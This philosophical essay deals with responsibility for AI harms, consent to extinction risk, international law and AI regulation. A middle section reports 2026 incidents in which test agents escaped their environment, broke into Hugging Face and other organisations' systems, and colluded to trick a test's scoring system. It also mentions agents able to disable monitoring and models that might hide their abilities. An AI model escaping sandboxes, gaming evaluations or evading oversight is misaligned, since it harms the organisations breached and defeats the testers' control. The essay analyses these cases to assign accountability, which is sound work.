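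According to Buddeberg, Iris Marion Young worried that people can escape individual liability by pleading ignorance, hiding behind an employer or pointing to their own powerlessness. An AI engineer could make all three excuses. Hedlund and Persson reject the plea of ignorance if the engineer could have found out what she didn't know, and they don't accept a manager's instructions as a complete excuse. But they leave open how much an employee with bills to pay should sacrifice for the common good. Acting together would reduce the sacrifice, because a company can replace one engineer who refuses an order much more easily than it can replace a thousand.

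Hedlund and Persson worry that responsibility can increase the power of those who carry it, and this worry applies to experts too. Being able to make a difference doesn't give anyone the right to decide which difference to make. For example, if engineers try to prevent harm by building ethical values into AI systems, somebody has to choose those values, and Hedlund and Persson don't want engineers to choose them alone. They want experts to explain how the technology works, warn of side effects and leave the choice of values to public debate. This would limit experts' power but not remove it, because they would still choose which facts to present.

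### Many hands and missing people

The problem of many hands is that it can be reasonable to hold a group responsible for an accident even though no member did enough, or knew enough, to be responsible for the whole outcome. A responsibility gap occurs when an AI system causes harm and no person seems properly responsible, usually because nobody could control or foresee what it did. *Uncovering the gap* (2025) argues that this gap reduces either to the problem of many hands or to the question of whether a group can be a responsible agent. Powerful AI systems come from large organisations, so they differ from the apparent counterexample of a lone inventor whose robot did something wholly unpredictable.

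When no individual is responsible, the organisation may be. Smith (2022), in *Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems*, offers an account of collective responsibility meant to help with both problems. But the philosopher Isaac Taylor, in *Collective Responsibility and Artificial Intelligence* (2024), finds that the existing models of collective responsibility either don't apply to AI or don't remove the harms that people associate with an absence of responsibility. For instance, a court can fine a company, but a bereaved family that wants somebody to admit a mistake may get only a statement from the company's lawyers.

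Wood (2024) replied to Taylor that in almost all military cases, one or more people are obviously responsible for the decision to deploy a weapon and for everything that follows from it. Outside the military, too, somebody usually decides to start a test or release a model. This is a good reason to look for responsibility in those decisions as well as at the moment the machine acts. But people who believe in responsibility gaps dispute whether responsibility for a decision extends to consequences nobody could have foreseen.

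### Too many people to answer

In *AI and Responsibility* (2024), Kiener argues that AI creates an abundance of responsible people. He uses "responsibility" to mean answerability. People are answerable if others can reasonably ask them to explain and justify what they did. He holds that people are answerable for a harm, even without being at fault, if they caused or contributed to it and already had an obligation to guard against that type of harm.

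Kiener's main example comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A lorry driver who has taken every reasonable care runs over a child through bad luck. He isn't to blame, but it would be callous to act as if the death had nothing to do with him. The child's parents can ask him what happened, and he owes them an answer, even if he can only say that he took care and it wasn't enough.

In one of Kiener's AI examples, an engineer has written software that speeds a car up when its sensors detect a gap in the fog, and the car's owner has fitted fuel-saving tyres that grip poorly on wet roads. The car skids and crashes, though neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused this. Kiener holds both people answerable for the whole crash, and testers, regulators and designers may be answerable too. An extra contributor doesn't reduce anyone's answerability, though the size of a person's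 contribution can affect how strong their duty to answer is and whom to ask first.

This works even for systems that nobody fully understands. Buddeberg points out that when no one knows why an AI system reached a result, the person supervising it can explain only why people used it. Kiener could accept that as an answer, because he doesn't require a detailed account of how the system works.

When many people are responsible, holding all of them answerable is impractical, but picking out a few seems arbitrary and unjust. Kiener suggests that somebody can volunteer, which makes it fair for others to hold that person answerable. The dilemma also seems milder than he makes it. He thinks greater responsibility can be a reason to ask someone first, so investigators can start with the company that ran the system and work outwards.

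Kiener thinks a good practice of answering would leave little need for blame unless the answers revealed fault. Taylor's doubt about collective responsibility could also apply here, because victims may want compensation or a change in a company's conduct as well as an explanation.

### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of experimental models in an environment that should have been isolated. AI agents running on these models reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to a test and found that they had reached five customer datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models,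 investigated with Redwood Research, an AI safety group. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents had also worked together for days on ways to trick the test's scoring system.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. It found these incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs. The models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a misconfigured test environment run by another company had connected them. The UK's AI Security Institute reported a separate incident on 4 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the testers had deliberately given that model internet access, and that it took unauthorised actions online.

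California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes his office's claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models "it knew to be dangerous" without proper oversight. The allegation raises the question of what anyone could have foreseen.

Responsibility for a harm rarely requires being able to predict its details. A lorry driver, for example, has to guard against collisions in general. Probably nobody could have predicted that hundreds of agents would attack Hugging Face that week, but it was much easier to foresee that a model might leave a test and break into a real system, since OpenAI was testing skills of that kind. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports Bonta's point that the company had warned of AI-powered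 cyberattacks for nearly a decade. In August 2025, Häggström had also passed on a warning from METR that a model can be dangerous before its release, because testers have to run it to find out whether it is safe. His example was a model that manipulates the testers, but the general problem was public knowledge eleven months before the attack.

Outsiders had much less information. The complaint, as Xinhua summarises it, alleges that OpenAI told investigators its agents had escaped its control more than 80 times in tests, but had made only 27 of these cases public. If that is right, outsiders could not have learned from about two-thirds of them. Like any company with a website, Hugging Face could foresee attacks in general, but it had no particular reason to expect one from OpenAI's test.

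Bonta accuses OpenAI of knowing its models were dangerous, which would be closer to recklessness than negligence. OpenAI could reply that the risk had a good purpose, because somebody has to test dangerous abilities before release. But a good reason for running a test doesn't excuse monitoring it poorly, just as a driver speeding an injured passenger to hospital still has to switch on the headlights. Anthropic's three incidents look more like negligence, because the company believed its models had no connection. Anthropic called them a "failure of operational security", according to TechSpot. They are also a small case of the problem of many hands, since one company wrote the instructions and another ran the environment.

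OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told CBS News that the suit seemed to "single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. This is close to Kiener's worry about picking out a few people among many. The Decoder reported soon after the attack that METR had documented dozens of similar incidents across all the major AI companies. But California is suing the company whose agents carried out this attack, not one chosen at random, and other companies' failings don't excuse OpenAI's. If every laboratory had identified the problem, it is also harder to argue that OpenAI could not have foreseen it.

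Bonta linked how people describe the danger to whom they hold responsible. He contrasted "science fiction fantasies of rogue AI systems run amok" with his own explanation, a company culture that put growth ahead of safety. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and said that capable agents could now take dangerous actions "that no human directed". Both descriptions may be accurate. Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face, but people chose the models, the environment and the amount of monitoring, and the suit is about those choices.

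California wants court orders requiring OpenAI to change its practices, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and penalties of $2,500 per violation for each of two defendants. If a court counted each of 80 incidents once against both, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. The court might count violations differently, for example by including misleading statements, but the orders are likely to matter more than the penalties. OpenAI will also find it harder to say that a similar attack was unforeseeable. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), California notes in the suit that OpenAI reported in October that some of its internal agents could disable monitoring.

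### When nobody would be left to ask

After extinction, nobody would be left to demand an explanation, as people could after the Hugging Face attack, which killed no one. Experts would still have a forward-looking responsibility beforehand, but with no threat of a lawsuit to enforce it. A company that expects to pay for an ordinary accident has a financial reason to prevent it, but no court could collect damages after extinction. Even a disaster that killed one person in a thousand would cost far more than any company could pay. At $10 million a death, eight million deaths would cost $80 trillion, most of what the world produces in a year.

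Developers could instead have to answer for the risk itself. Buddeberg understands responsibility as a duty to justify one's conduct to everyone it may affect, both before and after acting. On this view, a company must justify its conduct to the public while it is still training a model, even if the model never hurts anyone.

Kiener's condition doesn't go this far, because it applies only to people who have contributed to actual harm. In a variation on his car example, Dan's settings cause a crash that Carol's faulty backup system would have caused anyway, and only Dan has to answer for it. That may be right for a car crash, but it would be a poor rule for existential risk, because a developer that took enormous risks and was lucky would have nothing to answer for.

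Accumulative risk is different because, for most of the decline, some people would be alive to ask questions, but too many would have to answer. If a society's institutions failed after decades of damage from AI, millions of engineers, managers and officials might each have contributed a little. Kiener's dilemma would then be at its worst, and it would be more practical to give particular organisations the job of watching for the damage early on.

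### The careful company at the front

Developers often defend themselves by saying that somebody will build powerful AI anyway, so it is better for a careful company to lead than a careless one. A company without its own advanced models would find it harder to study how such models fail, and governments might give it less attention. Häggström thinks the belief that a careful company should lead helps explain how the leading companies began. DeepMind's founders wanted to create superintelligence for everyone's benefit, OpenAI's founders distrusted DeepMind, and the founders of Anthropic and xAI distrusted OpenAI.

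OpenAI (2025) drew a related contrast in a letter to Bonta about its corporate structure, describing itself as pursuing its mission against rivals "focused on private gain". That argument concerns who would benefit from AI, not who would build it more safely.

These companies' leaders can't claim to be unaware of the risk. Häggström recalls that Sam Altman of OpenAI described the worst case as "lights out for all of us", and that Dario Amodei of Anthropic put the risk at 10 to 25 per cent. If their conduct is wrong, it is therefore reckless rather than negligent. Häggström argues that an explanation for what they do is not automatically an excuse. He compares a company that profits from its work and says someone else will do it anyway to a player who always betrays the others in a game where everyone would do better by cooperating.

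That reply doesn't fully answer the claim that one's own company is safer, which could be sincere and even true. Suppose a careful company's system would have a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, a careless company's would have a 20 per cent chance, and only the first system finished matters. If the careful company stays out, the risk is 20 per cent. If it joins and has an even chance of finishing first, the risk falls to 12.5 per cent. But if the competition makes both companies hurry, so that their risks rise to 10 and 30 per cent, the overall risk is again 20 per cent, the same as if the careful company had stayed out.

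The defence therefore depends on how much a company's entry speeds up everyone else, which the company is badly placed to judge impartially. Several companies can each believe they are the careful one, but they can't all be right. Even a company that is right has only a reason to take part, and it still has to take the precautions that were supposed to make it better than its rivals.

Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, have also argued for spreading AI widely. The Los Angeles Times quotes their comparison with cars, which became safer through better roads and the enforcement of traffic and seat-belt laws. The comparison makes much of society responsible for coping with AI. That is sensible for ordinary harms but less reassuring for existential risk, because road safety improved over decades in which people could learn from crashes.

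### Who has to show that it is safe

Häggström holds that developers bear the burden of proof and should have to demonstrate convincingly, before they deploy a model, that its existential risk is small. He mostly asserts this, but there are good reasons for it. Developers create the risk, profit from the product and know more about it than anyone else. And if the public had to prove that the risk was large, a company could win the argument by keeping its test results secret.

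Developers rely mainly on testing to show that a model is safe, but Häggström thinks present methods cannot establish this. No finite set of tests covers every situation a model will meet. A capable model might also hide its abilities, so testers would have to know it was honest before they could trust the results. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it reported only that the model was "probably not yet capable" of copying itself and gathering resources without human help, and called for further research.

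Anthropic's figures show how easily tests can miss rare behaviour. TechSpot reports that the three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. If each run had independently carried that chance of a break-in, a tester who did 10,000 runs would have had a 65 per cent chance of seeing none. The runs were not really independent, so this is only a rough guide. Even with independent runs, a tester would need about three million without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that the true rate was below one in a million, and that confidence would apply only to conditions like those in the tests.

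Häggström asks developers to show that the risk is small, not that it is zero. It is still fair to doubt that any developer could do this, but they could offer evidence besides test results, such as limits on what a system can access or an understanding of how it works inside. Delay could also do harm, for instance if a model could help to find new medicines. If the evidence fell short, keeping the burden of proof on developers would make everyone wait for those medicines, while shifting it to the public would expose everyone to a risk nobody had measured.

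The events of 2026 suggest that developers should carry this burden earlier than Häggström's wording requires. One of the two models in the Hugging Face attack was unreleased, and the harm came from the testing itself. A company should therefore have to show that its test environment is secure before it runs a dangerous model there, much as a laboratory has to secure its containment before it handles a deadly virus. Häggström doesn't expect companies to accept such a burden voluntarily, because their incentives discourage it. He thinks it will probably take fierce regulation, starting in the United States.

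## What governments and the public owe, and who may accept the risk

Even strict regulation would leave some risk, so someone has to decide whether humanity should accept it. In Häggström's example, the taxi driver at least asks his passengers before he tries to jump the bridge. Häggström points out that Sam Altman has asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives a new AI model might endanger. It seems wrong to risk people's lives without their permission, but it is hard to say what would count as permission in this case.

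### Why informed consent fails

In medicine, informed consent means that a doctor explains a treatment and its risks and proceeds only if the patient freely agrees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* notes that this gives a single non-expert a veto, even against the will of many others.

A patient's veto works because a treatment mostly affects that patient. If she refuses an operation, the surgeon can still operate on other patients. But nobody can opt out of a risk of extinction, so respecting one refusal would mean stopping the project for everyone. Häggström takes the resulting dilemma from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. If everyone affected has a veto, most large engineering projects will stop, because somebody always objects to a dam or an airport. If a refusal doesn't stop the project, the people who refused have to bear the risk anyway, and Hansson thinks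 it would be wrong to call that informed consent because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out".

Hansson also objects that informed consent lets people accept or reject a finished proposal but gives them no part in working out the alternatives. A public that could only say yes or no to a new AI model couldn't ask for a slower release, or for a narrower system that designs medicines but can't write software.

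The level of acceptable risk depends on the rule for combining people's answers. Suppose five people would accept extinction risks of at most 5 per cent, 2 per cent, 0.5 per cent, 0.01 per cent and zero in return for what AI offers. If each has a veto, no risk is acceptable. Under majority rule the limit is 0.5 per cent, because three of the five would accept that much. If any one of them can go ahead alone, the limit is 5 per cent. The present arrangement is roughly this last one, since any company with enough money and skill can build a more powerful system unless a government stops it.

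### What democratic authorisation would require

Häggström concludes that informed consent is the wrong standard, but that AI companies still need democratically legitimate consent from the population as a whole. Their plans, even if successful, are likely to upend the labour market and transform the rest of society. Democratic consent would require voters who understood AI risk and election campaigns centred on it, and in August 2025 he saw neither.

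He also cites polls suggesting that a silent majority, at least in the West, wants to slow the race towards superintelligence. Those polls give politicians a reason to take up the issue, but a poll can't authorise anything, because most people answer without having heard the arguments and nobody has to act on the result.

Even an ideal election would leave difficulties. Americans make up about 4 per cent of the world's population, so a vote in the United States couldn't consent for Nigerians or Indonesians. Children and people not yet born can't vote. Elections also work partly because voters can dismiss a government that chose badly, which they couldn't do after extinction. A vote would still be much better than a decision by a company's board, because the voters would at least be among the people at risk.

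### A small field and its values

Voters also depend on somebody to explain the risks and what could be done about them. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue that the scholars who study existential risk are too few and too alike to define it for humanity or choose the remedies.

Cremer and Kemp call the field's dominant outlook the "techno-utopian approach" and identify three beliefs in it. Total utilitarianism holds that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total wellbeing. Transhumanism values exploring ways of living beyond present human limits. Strong longtermism often puts the far future first. Under one of Bostrom's definitions, it is an existential catastrophe if humanity never reaches technological maturity. A billion years of peaceful, equal and sustainable life without much new technology would then be in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war.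 Cremer and Kemp reasonably doubt that most people would agree.

Cremer and Kemp's evidence about the field is uneven. In one survey, fewer than a quarter of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the family of theories to which utilitarianism belongs. A 2007 survey of 760 members of a transhumanist association found that 90 per cent were men, but that does not show how many scholars of existential risk are men. There is stronger evidence that most of the field works in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, and that much of its money comes from billionaires. Cremer and Kemp accept that an unrepresentative view can be correct, but they think it is risky to rely on only one such view when nobody knows which moral theory is right.

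These values can influence the choice of remedy. Cremer and Kemp complain that Ord's *The Precipice* recommends research on aligned AI instead of delaying AI, stopping it or putting it under democratic control. They are more alarmed by Bostrom's suggestion that, if almost anyone could make weapons of mass destruction, everyone might have to wear a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones so that officials could intervene in time. Some people would consider that system a catastrophe in itself. Cremer and Kemp use the term "response risks" for dangers created by attempts to reduce another danger.

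They give three reasons for democracy: humanity's future is a shared project, diverse groups judge better, and ordinary citizens would block extreme measures, such as sacrificing a billion living people for a tiny improvement in the odds of a splendid future. They want deliberative assemblies to examine the field's recommendations, with citizens hearing and discussing evidence before they decide. A wider group of citizens would then have to approve the policies.

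The argument about better judgement is the weakest. It relies partly on work by Hong and Page, who showed in a mathematical model that a diverse group of problem-solvers can outperform a more uniform group whose members are individually better. It doesn't follow that a random group of citizens would estimate the chance of an AI takeover better than researchers would. The hope that citizens would block extreme measures is more convincing, though they could do so only if they knew what experts and officials were proposing.

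The criticism also has less force against warnings of extinction than against talk of humanity's lost potential. People who share a background and politics can still be right about a danger. Cremer and Kemp think most people would agree that extinction is worth avoiding, and that the deeper disagreement is over which other futures to protect.

### How much to delegate

A defender of the field could reply that democracy is slow. An assembly might need a year to choose its members and hear the evidence, while companies release new models every few months. People already let central banks set interest rates and regulators approve medicines. Cremer and Kemp could accept some of this, because they treat how democratic a decision is as a matter of degree.

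Expertise justifies delegating only some decisions about AI to researchers. A surgeon may know far more than the patient about an operation, but the patient decides whether to have it. Modern medicine therefore no longer supports Plato's argument against democracy, which compared rulers with the physicians to whom sick people must go for help. Similarly, an AI researcher may be the best judge of how likely a system is to escape control, but this gives her no special authority to decide whether its benefits are worth the danger.

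Urgency is a more dangerous argument, because governments have often used emergencies to take powers and then kept them. The US Congress adopted the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and Cremer and Kemp trace much of the country's later surveillance network to it. They also cite a study that found more deaths in natural disasters where governments used more emergency powers, after allowing for the severity of the disaster.

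Urgency is a better reason to delegate the power to delay an AI model than the power to approve one. If officials wrongly delay a model for six months, people lose six months of its benefits, which may include some lives, but nobody can correct the mistake of approving a model that ends humanity. A parliament could therefore let a small expert body stop a training run at once, subject to a later vote, and keep for itself any decision to accept more risk.

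### Whether international law already requires regulation

People who can't individually refuse a risk depend on governments to protect them. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that international law already obliges governments to regulate AI because AI might cause human extinction.

Druzin and colleagues begin with the precautionary principle. In its best-known version, from the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, governments may not use a lack of full scientific certainty to justify postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Small island countries relied on this idea in the climate negotiations, when the evidence was weaker than it is now. Vanuatu's ambassador said in 1991 that they couldn't wait for conclusive proof: "The proof, we fear, will kill us." Druzin and colleagues argue that the principle has since spread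 to public health and dangerous technologies. It would then cover AI, even though scientists disagree about whether the threat exists.

Under the right to life, governments must not kill people arbitrarily, and they also have a positive obligation to protect life. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, holds that this obligation covers reasonably foreseeable threats and that a government can be in breach even if nobody dies. The European Court of Human Rights has held that governments must regulate the licensing, operation, security and supervision of dangerous activities. A country can also be responsible for harm that begins on its territory and reaches people elsewhere. This would matter for AI because a few countries host the leading companies and everyone shares the danger.

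The argument is open to challenge on whether precaution binds governments and whether it shifts the burden of proof to developers. A World Trade Organization panel observed in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a principle of general or customary international law, and some scholars confine it to the environment. The principle may also permit governments to act without requiring them to. Druzin and colleagues, like Häggström, would like developers to have to prove that their products are safe, but concede that this reading of the principle lacks enough international support. In 2010 the International Court of Justice declined to shift the burden of proof on precautionary grounds in a dispute over pulp mills on the River Uruguay.

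The right-to-life precedents are also less helpful than they look. In *Daniel Billy v. Australia*, the Human Rights Committee considered a threat from rising seas 10 to 15 years ahead, but most of its members did not find that Australia had violated the right to life. One of the European Court's leading cases concerned a rubbish tip in Turkey where a methane explosion had already killed 39 people. Experts had warned of the explosion, and its mechanism was well understood. A court ruling on extinction by AI would have no past deaths or agreed mechanism to rely on.

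Human rights law also binds governments, and private companies have duties under it only if governments impose them. Courts leave governments considerable freedom in how to do this. Druzin and colleagues deliberately don't say what form the regulation should take, so a government could pass a weak law and claim to have complied. The law is also hard to enforce. The United States has not accepted the procedure that lets individuals complain to the Human Rights Committee, and China signed the Covenant in 1998 without ratifying it. Druzin and colleagues answer that the right to life binds every country under customary law, but that doesn't provide a court to enforce it.

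Some critics object to precaution itself. The legal scholar John McGinnis argues that AI's benefits are certain and substantial, while there is no consensus that it poses an existential risk. The right to life might even count against strict rules if they delayed medical advances. In reply, Druzin and colleagues cite Cass Sunstein, perhaps the best-known critic of the precautionary principle. Sunstein accepts strong precautions against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. This is a good answer to critics who rely on him, but he also wants governments to choose the cheapest effective means, so his view doesn't lead directly to a ban. The legal argument is therefore more convincing as a case for what courts should decide than as a description of what they have decided.

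### The law in December 2026

Druzin and colleagues wrote before several governments took new powers over the most capable models. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes three US state laws. California's Senate Bill 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's Senate Bill 315 take effect at the start of 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large developers. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026) explains the powers the European Commission gained under the EU's AI Act on 2 August 2026.

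Congress has passed nothing comparable. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three proposals, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a more drastic bill, which Reason criticised in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026).

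| Law or proposal | Status | Who has duties | Main content |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | In force | Developers of the most capable models | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report incidents within 15 days |
| RAISE Act (New York) | From 1 January 2027 | Developers with annual revenue over $500 million | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
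| SB 315 (Illinois) | From the start of 2027 | Large developers | Similar duties, with independent audits from 2028 |
| AI Act (EU) | Commission's powers in force | Providers of general-purpose models | The Commission can evaluate models, restrict sales and impose fines |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in Congress | Developers and a new regulator | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Bill in Congress | Developers and a new regulator | Approval before the release of an advanced model |
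| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Developers and a new regulator | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for models' unintended actions against others |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bill in Congress | Anyone developing advanced AI | A ban on superintelligence and a pause in advanced development |

Existing laws place duties mainly on developers, which fits the view that those who create a risk and can reduce it should do most of the work. But Druzin and colleagues describe an obligation that governments have. The Commission has the power to evaluate a dangerous model, which is weaker than an obligation, and a citizen who thinks it should have done so may have no way to make it act.

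The three US state laws also depend heavily on disclosure. A developer must publish a safety framework, but it writes the framework itself. Hedlund, who studied the EU's rules while officials were still working on them, asked whether obligations are burdens or assets for those who have them. A duty to write one's own safety rules is partly an asset, because it gives a company influence over what counts as safe. Illinois's audits should reduce this advantage if the auditors don't depend on the companies for future business.

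New York's fine for a first violation is at most $1 million. The EU's can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with an annual turnover of $20 billion, the EU maximum would be $600 million, 600 times New York's.

Timing may matter even more, because a rule like the MONITOR Act's, which requires approval before release, could come too late to prevent an attack during testing, like the one on Hugging Face. Evaluators inside the company might notice the danger earlier. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents' break-ins, which may soon clarify how far EU law reaches. Some lawyers argue that an exemption for research covers the tests.

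None of this amounts to the authorisation Häggström wants. The laws have some democratic support because elected legislators passed them, but no legislature has asked its voters how much risk of extinction they would accept.

### What citizens owe

Citizens have some responsibility, but less than governments or companies because they have less influence. Persson and Hedlund compare citizens' position with that of people who worry about the environment, whose duties as voters and consumers philosophers have debated for decades. Persson and Hedlund don't say what anyone should do in a particular situation.

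Voting is probably the most valuable thing most citizens can do. If a vote has a one in 10 million chance of deciding a national election, and the better government would lower the risk of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point, the vote saves 0.8 lives in expectation (8 billion × 0.001 × 0.0000001). These numbers are invented, and multiplying tiny chances by huge stakes is as questionable here as elsewhere. But the example shows that a voter can have a good reason to consider AI policy even though one vote rarely decides an election.

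A vote does this much good only if the voter can tell which government would be better, so citizens also have some duty to inform themselves. Most would need to know only that experts disagree about extinction, what the candidates propose, and who checks the companies' claims, not how a language model works. Governments have to make this possible, because voters can't take account of an AI model's escape from a test if the company keeps it secret. In 2009, in *Tătar v. Romania*, the European Court of Human Rights found against Romania partly because it had failed to inform the public about an industrial risk.

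Consumer choice is a weaker tool. Someone who cancels a $20 monthly subscription takes $240 a year from a company that may earn $20 billion, or about one part in 83 million. A large boycott would be more effective, but many people use AI because their employer requires it, and customers can't easily tell which company is more careful. Buying a subscription also doesn't show consent to the risk, and a catastrophe would kill people who have never used a chatbot as well.

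### How to win support for a ban

Some campaigners want citizens to demand a ban on research that could make AI powerful enough to threaten humanity. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne think an accident may provide the best opportunity to win one, and want people worried about AI to be ready to use it. Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred share the aim but criticise the method. In *Automation and Its Discontents*, they doubt that it is permissible to make serious accidents much more likely for the sake of a ban that may never come and may not be necessary.

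They also doubt it would work. If an AI system killed a few people, companies could describe the cause as a glitch they had already fixed. A much worse accident might come too late for a ban to help. There might also be no warning, if dangerous systems pretended to be safe until they were powerful enough to act otherwise.

The events of 2026 partly ease this last worry, because AI agents broke into outside systems long before any of them could threaten humanity. But the events also support the worry about glitches, because Anthropic could truthfully blame its incidents on a misconfigured test environment, which sounds like something an engineer can fix. Sanders and Casar introduced their bill two months after the attack on Hugging Face, and Congress has not passed it.

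Sterri and Skjelbred would rather rely on anger about lost jobs. If AI replaces workers quickly in many countries, trade unions could demand a worldwide ban, and small businesses that feared ruin might join them. The change would have to be fast, because if it is gradual, some workers find new jobs, governments can make small concessions, and other workers may blame themselves for not retraining. Sterri and Skjelbred write that "workers need to feel the pain to rise to the occasion", and they therefore suggest that people who want a ban might have to support faster automation and oppose policies that soften its effects, such as a universal basic income.

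They admit this could increase the danger. Some skilled people who lost their jobs might use AI to commit atrocities. Voters might turn to authoritarian leaders, who would be less likely to cooperate on a ban, and tension between countries could make nuclear war more likely. They still think the strategy is less objectionable than exploiting accidents, because replacing workers with machines is generally acceptable in business ethics and has made most people richer in the long run.

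That defence isn't convincing. A firm that automates normally hopes to save money and doesn't want its former workers to suffer. Someone who opposes unemployment support to make those workers angry enough to protest is using their suffering as a means. Sterri and Skjelbred add that the plan might need some people to speed up automation while others organised its victims, and leave open whether this could stay secret. A ban won this way would have a poor claim to democratic consent, because its supporters wouldn't know that some of their allies had helped put them out of work.

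It might also come too late. Sterri and Skjelbred answer that investors won't pay for very powerful models unless earlier ones make money, so mass automation should arrive before the greatest danger. But companies can build and test a model well before it replaces many workers, as the attack by OpenAI's agents showed.

Cappelen and colleagues reply that they never proposed causing accidents, or even allowing them in the sense that matters morally. In their view, someone allows an accident if they knew how to prevent it and others would ordinarily expect them to help. Cappelen and colleagues want to put more effort into getting effective policy after an accident. Whether their strategy is permissible therefore depends on a person's job. A campaigner may draft a bill and wait for the right moment to promote it, but by this definition a safety engineer or regulator who neglects a known fault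 has allowed the accident.

Cappelen and colleagues also doubt that protests by workers would stop AI. The Luddites, who fought textile machinery in nineteenth-century England, failed, and later protests have usually delayed automation without ending it. The best exception they can find is New Jersey, which still bans drivers from pumping their own petrol. Workers in Europe might win a ban on AI there without affecting the United States or China, and countries without a ban would gain an economic advantage. Rapid automation could also make a ban harder, because an economy that depends on AI can't easily give it up. Cappelen and colleagues are unsure whether this would outweigh the extra public support for a ban.

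Near misses may be a better way to build public support for a ban than accidents or unemployment. An agent that escapes from a test without doing damage can alarm the public, but only if people hear about it. Laws that make companies report such incidents quickly and publicly would help campaigners argue for a ban, but they would also help opponents if the reports weren't alarming.

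## Whether cooperation can lower the risk without exaggerating it

Campaigners for a ban, their opponents, and researchers who think talk of extinction is a distraction could all use public reports of AI incidents. Some policies may therefore win support from people who disagree about how large the risk is. But even if researchers agreed on such policies, AI companies would still have to follow them. Each company may want the whole industry to be careful but still be afraid to slow down first.

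### Researchers of present and future harms

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, describe two seemingly separate communities. One studies immediate problems such as privacy and algorithmic bias, and the other studies less certain ones, such as AI with broad superhuman capabilities. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh think these issues are connected and that each community has good reasons to take the other's work seriously. For example, better ways to see how a system reaches its decisions could help a hospital find out why its diagnostic software treats Black and white patients differently, and help a laboratory find out why its model left a test environment.

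The labels "near-term" and "long-term" oversimplify the division because they mix up how soon a harm might happen, how certain it is, how bad it would be and how capable the AI would have to be. For example, someone who expects dangerous AI by 2029 isn't worried about the long term in any ordinary sense.

People disagree about how much uncertainty to tolerate before acting, and about what counts as evidence. For example, when an agent breaks out of a test, researchers differ over whether it shows a small-scale loss of control of AI or just a badly configured computer.

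Sætra and Danaher (2023) add, in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, that people who work on extinction are mostly willing to put numbers on risks, while many who work on bias see the choice of which risks to discuss as a political act, because it gives some people's fears priority over others'.

Sætra and Danaher suggest that both groups borrow from corporate risk management, where a risk matrix sorts dangers by likelihood and impact. They tentatively place extinction by runaway AI at low likelihood and very high impact, and discrimination at extremely high likelihood and lower impact. Managers should then put effort into each risk in proportion to its level, and plan for all of them together. In their example, a competent board at a chemical company would prepare both for spills this year and for a long-term threat to its whole way of doing business.

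The comparison is helpful, but a board has one budget and one company to protect, while AI researchers don't share a budget or an employer. The matrix also doesn't settle priorities, because two people who agree about every fact can still get opposite rankings by using different scales. Many organisations score likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiply. Extinction might then score 1 × 5 = 5 and discrimination 5 × 3 = 15, so discrimination comes first. If they used actual probabilities instead, even a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction would mean eight million expected deaths, which would put extinction far ahead.

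Sætra and Danaher note that a company could acknowledge the extinction warning but tolerate the risk for now, which is one standard response to risk. A company may reasonably tolerate a danger to its own profits, but it has no obvious right to tolerate a danger to everyone else.

Some critics would refuse to fill in the matrix. The linguist Emily Bender has said that people who worry about existential risk are "not natural allies" of those who work on present harms. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres connect longtermism with an ideology rooted in eugenics. Sætra and Danaher doubt, probably rightly, that such critics would compare probabilities with them. Any cooperation with these critics would have to work without agreement about the risks.

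### Agreeing on a policy for different reasons

Sætra and Danaher mention a more modest possibility, which they credit to Stix and Maas. The two sides could call a truce and support regulation in a few areas where their concerns overlap, such as audits of algorithms and bans on military uses of AI.

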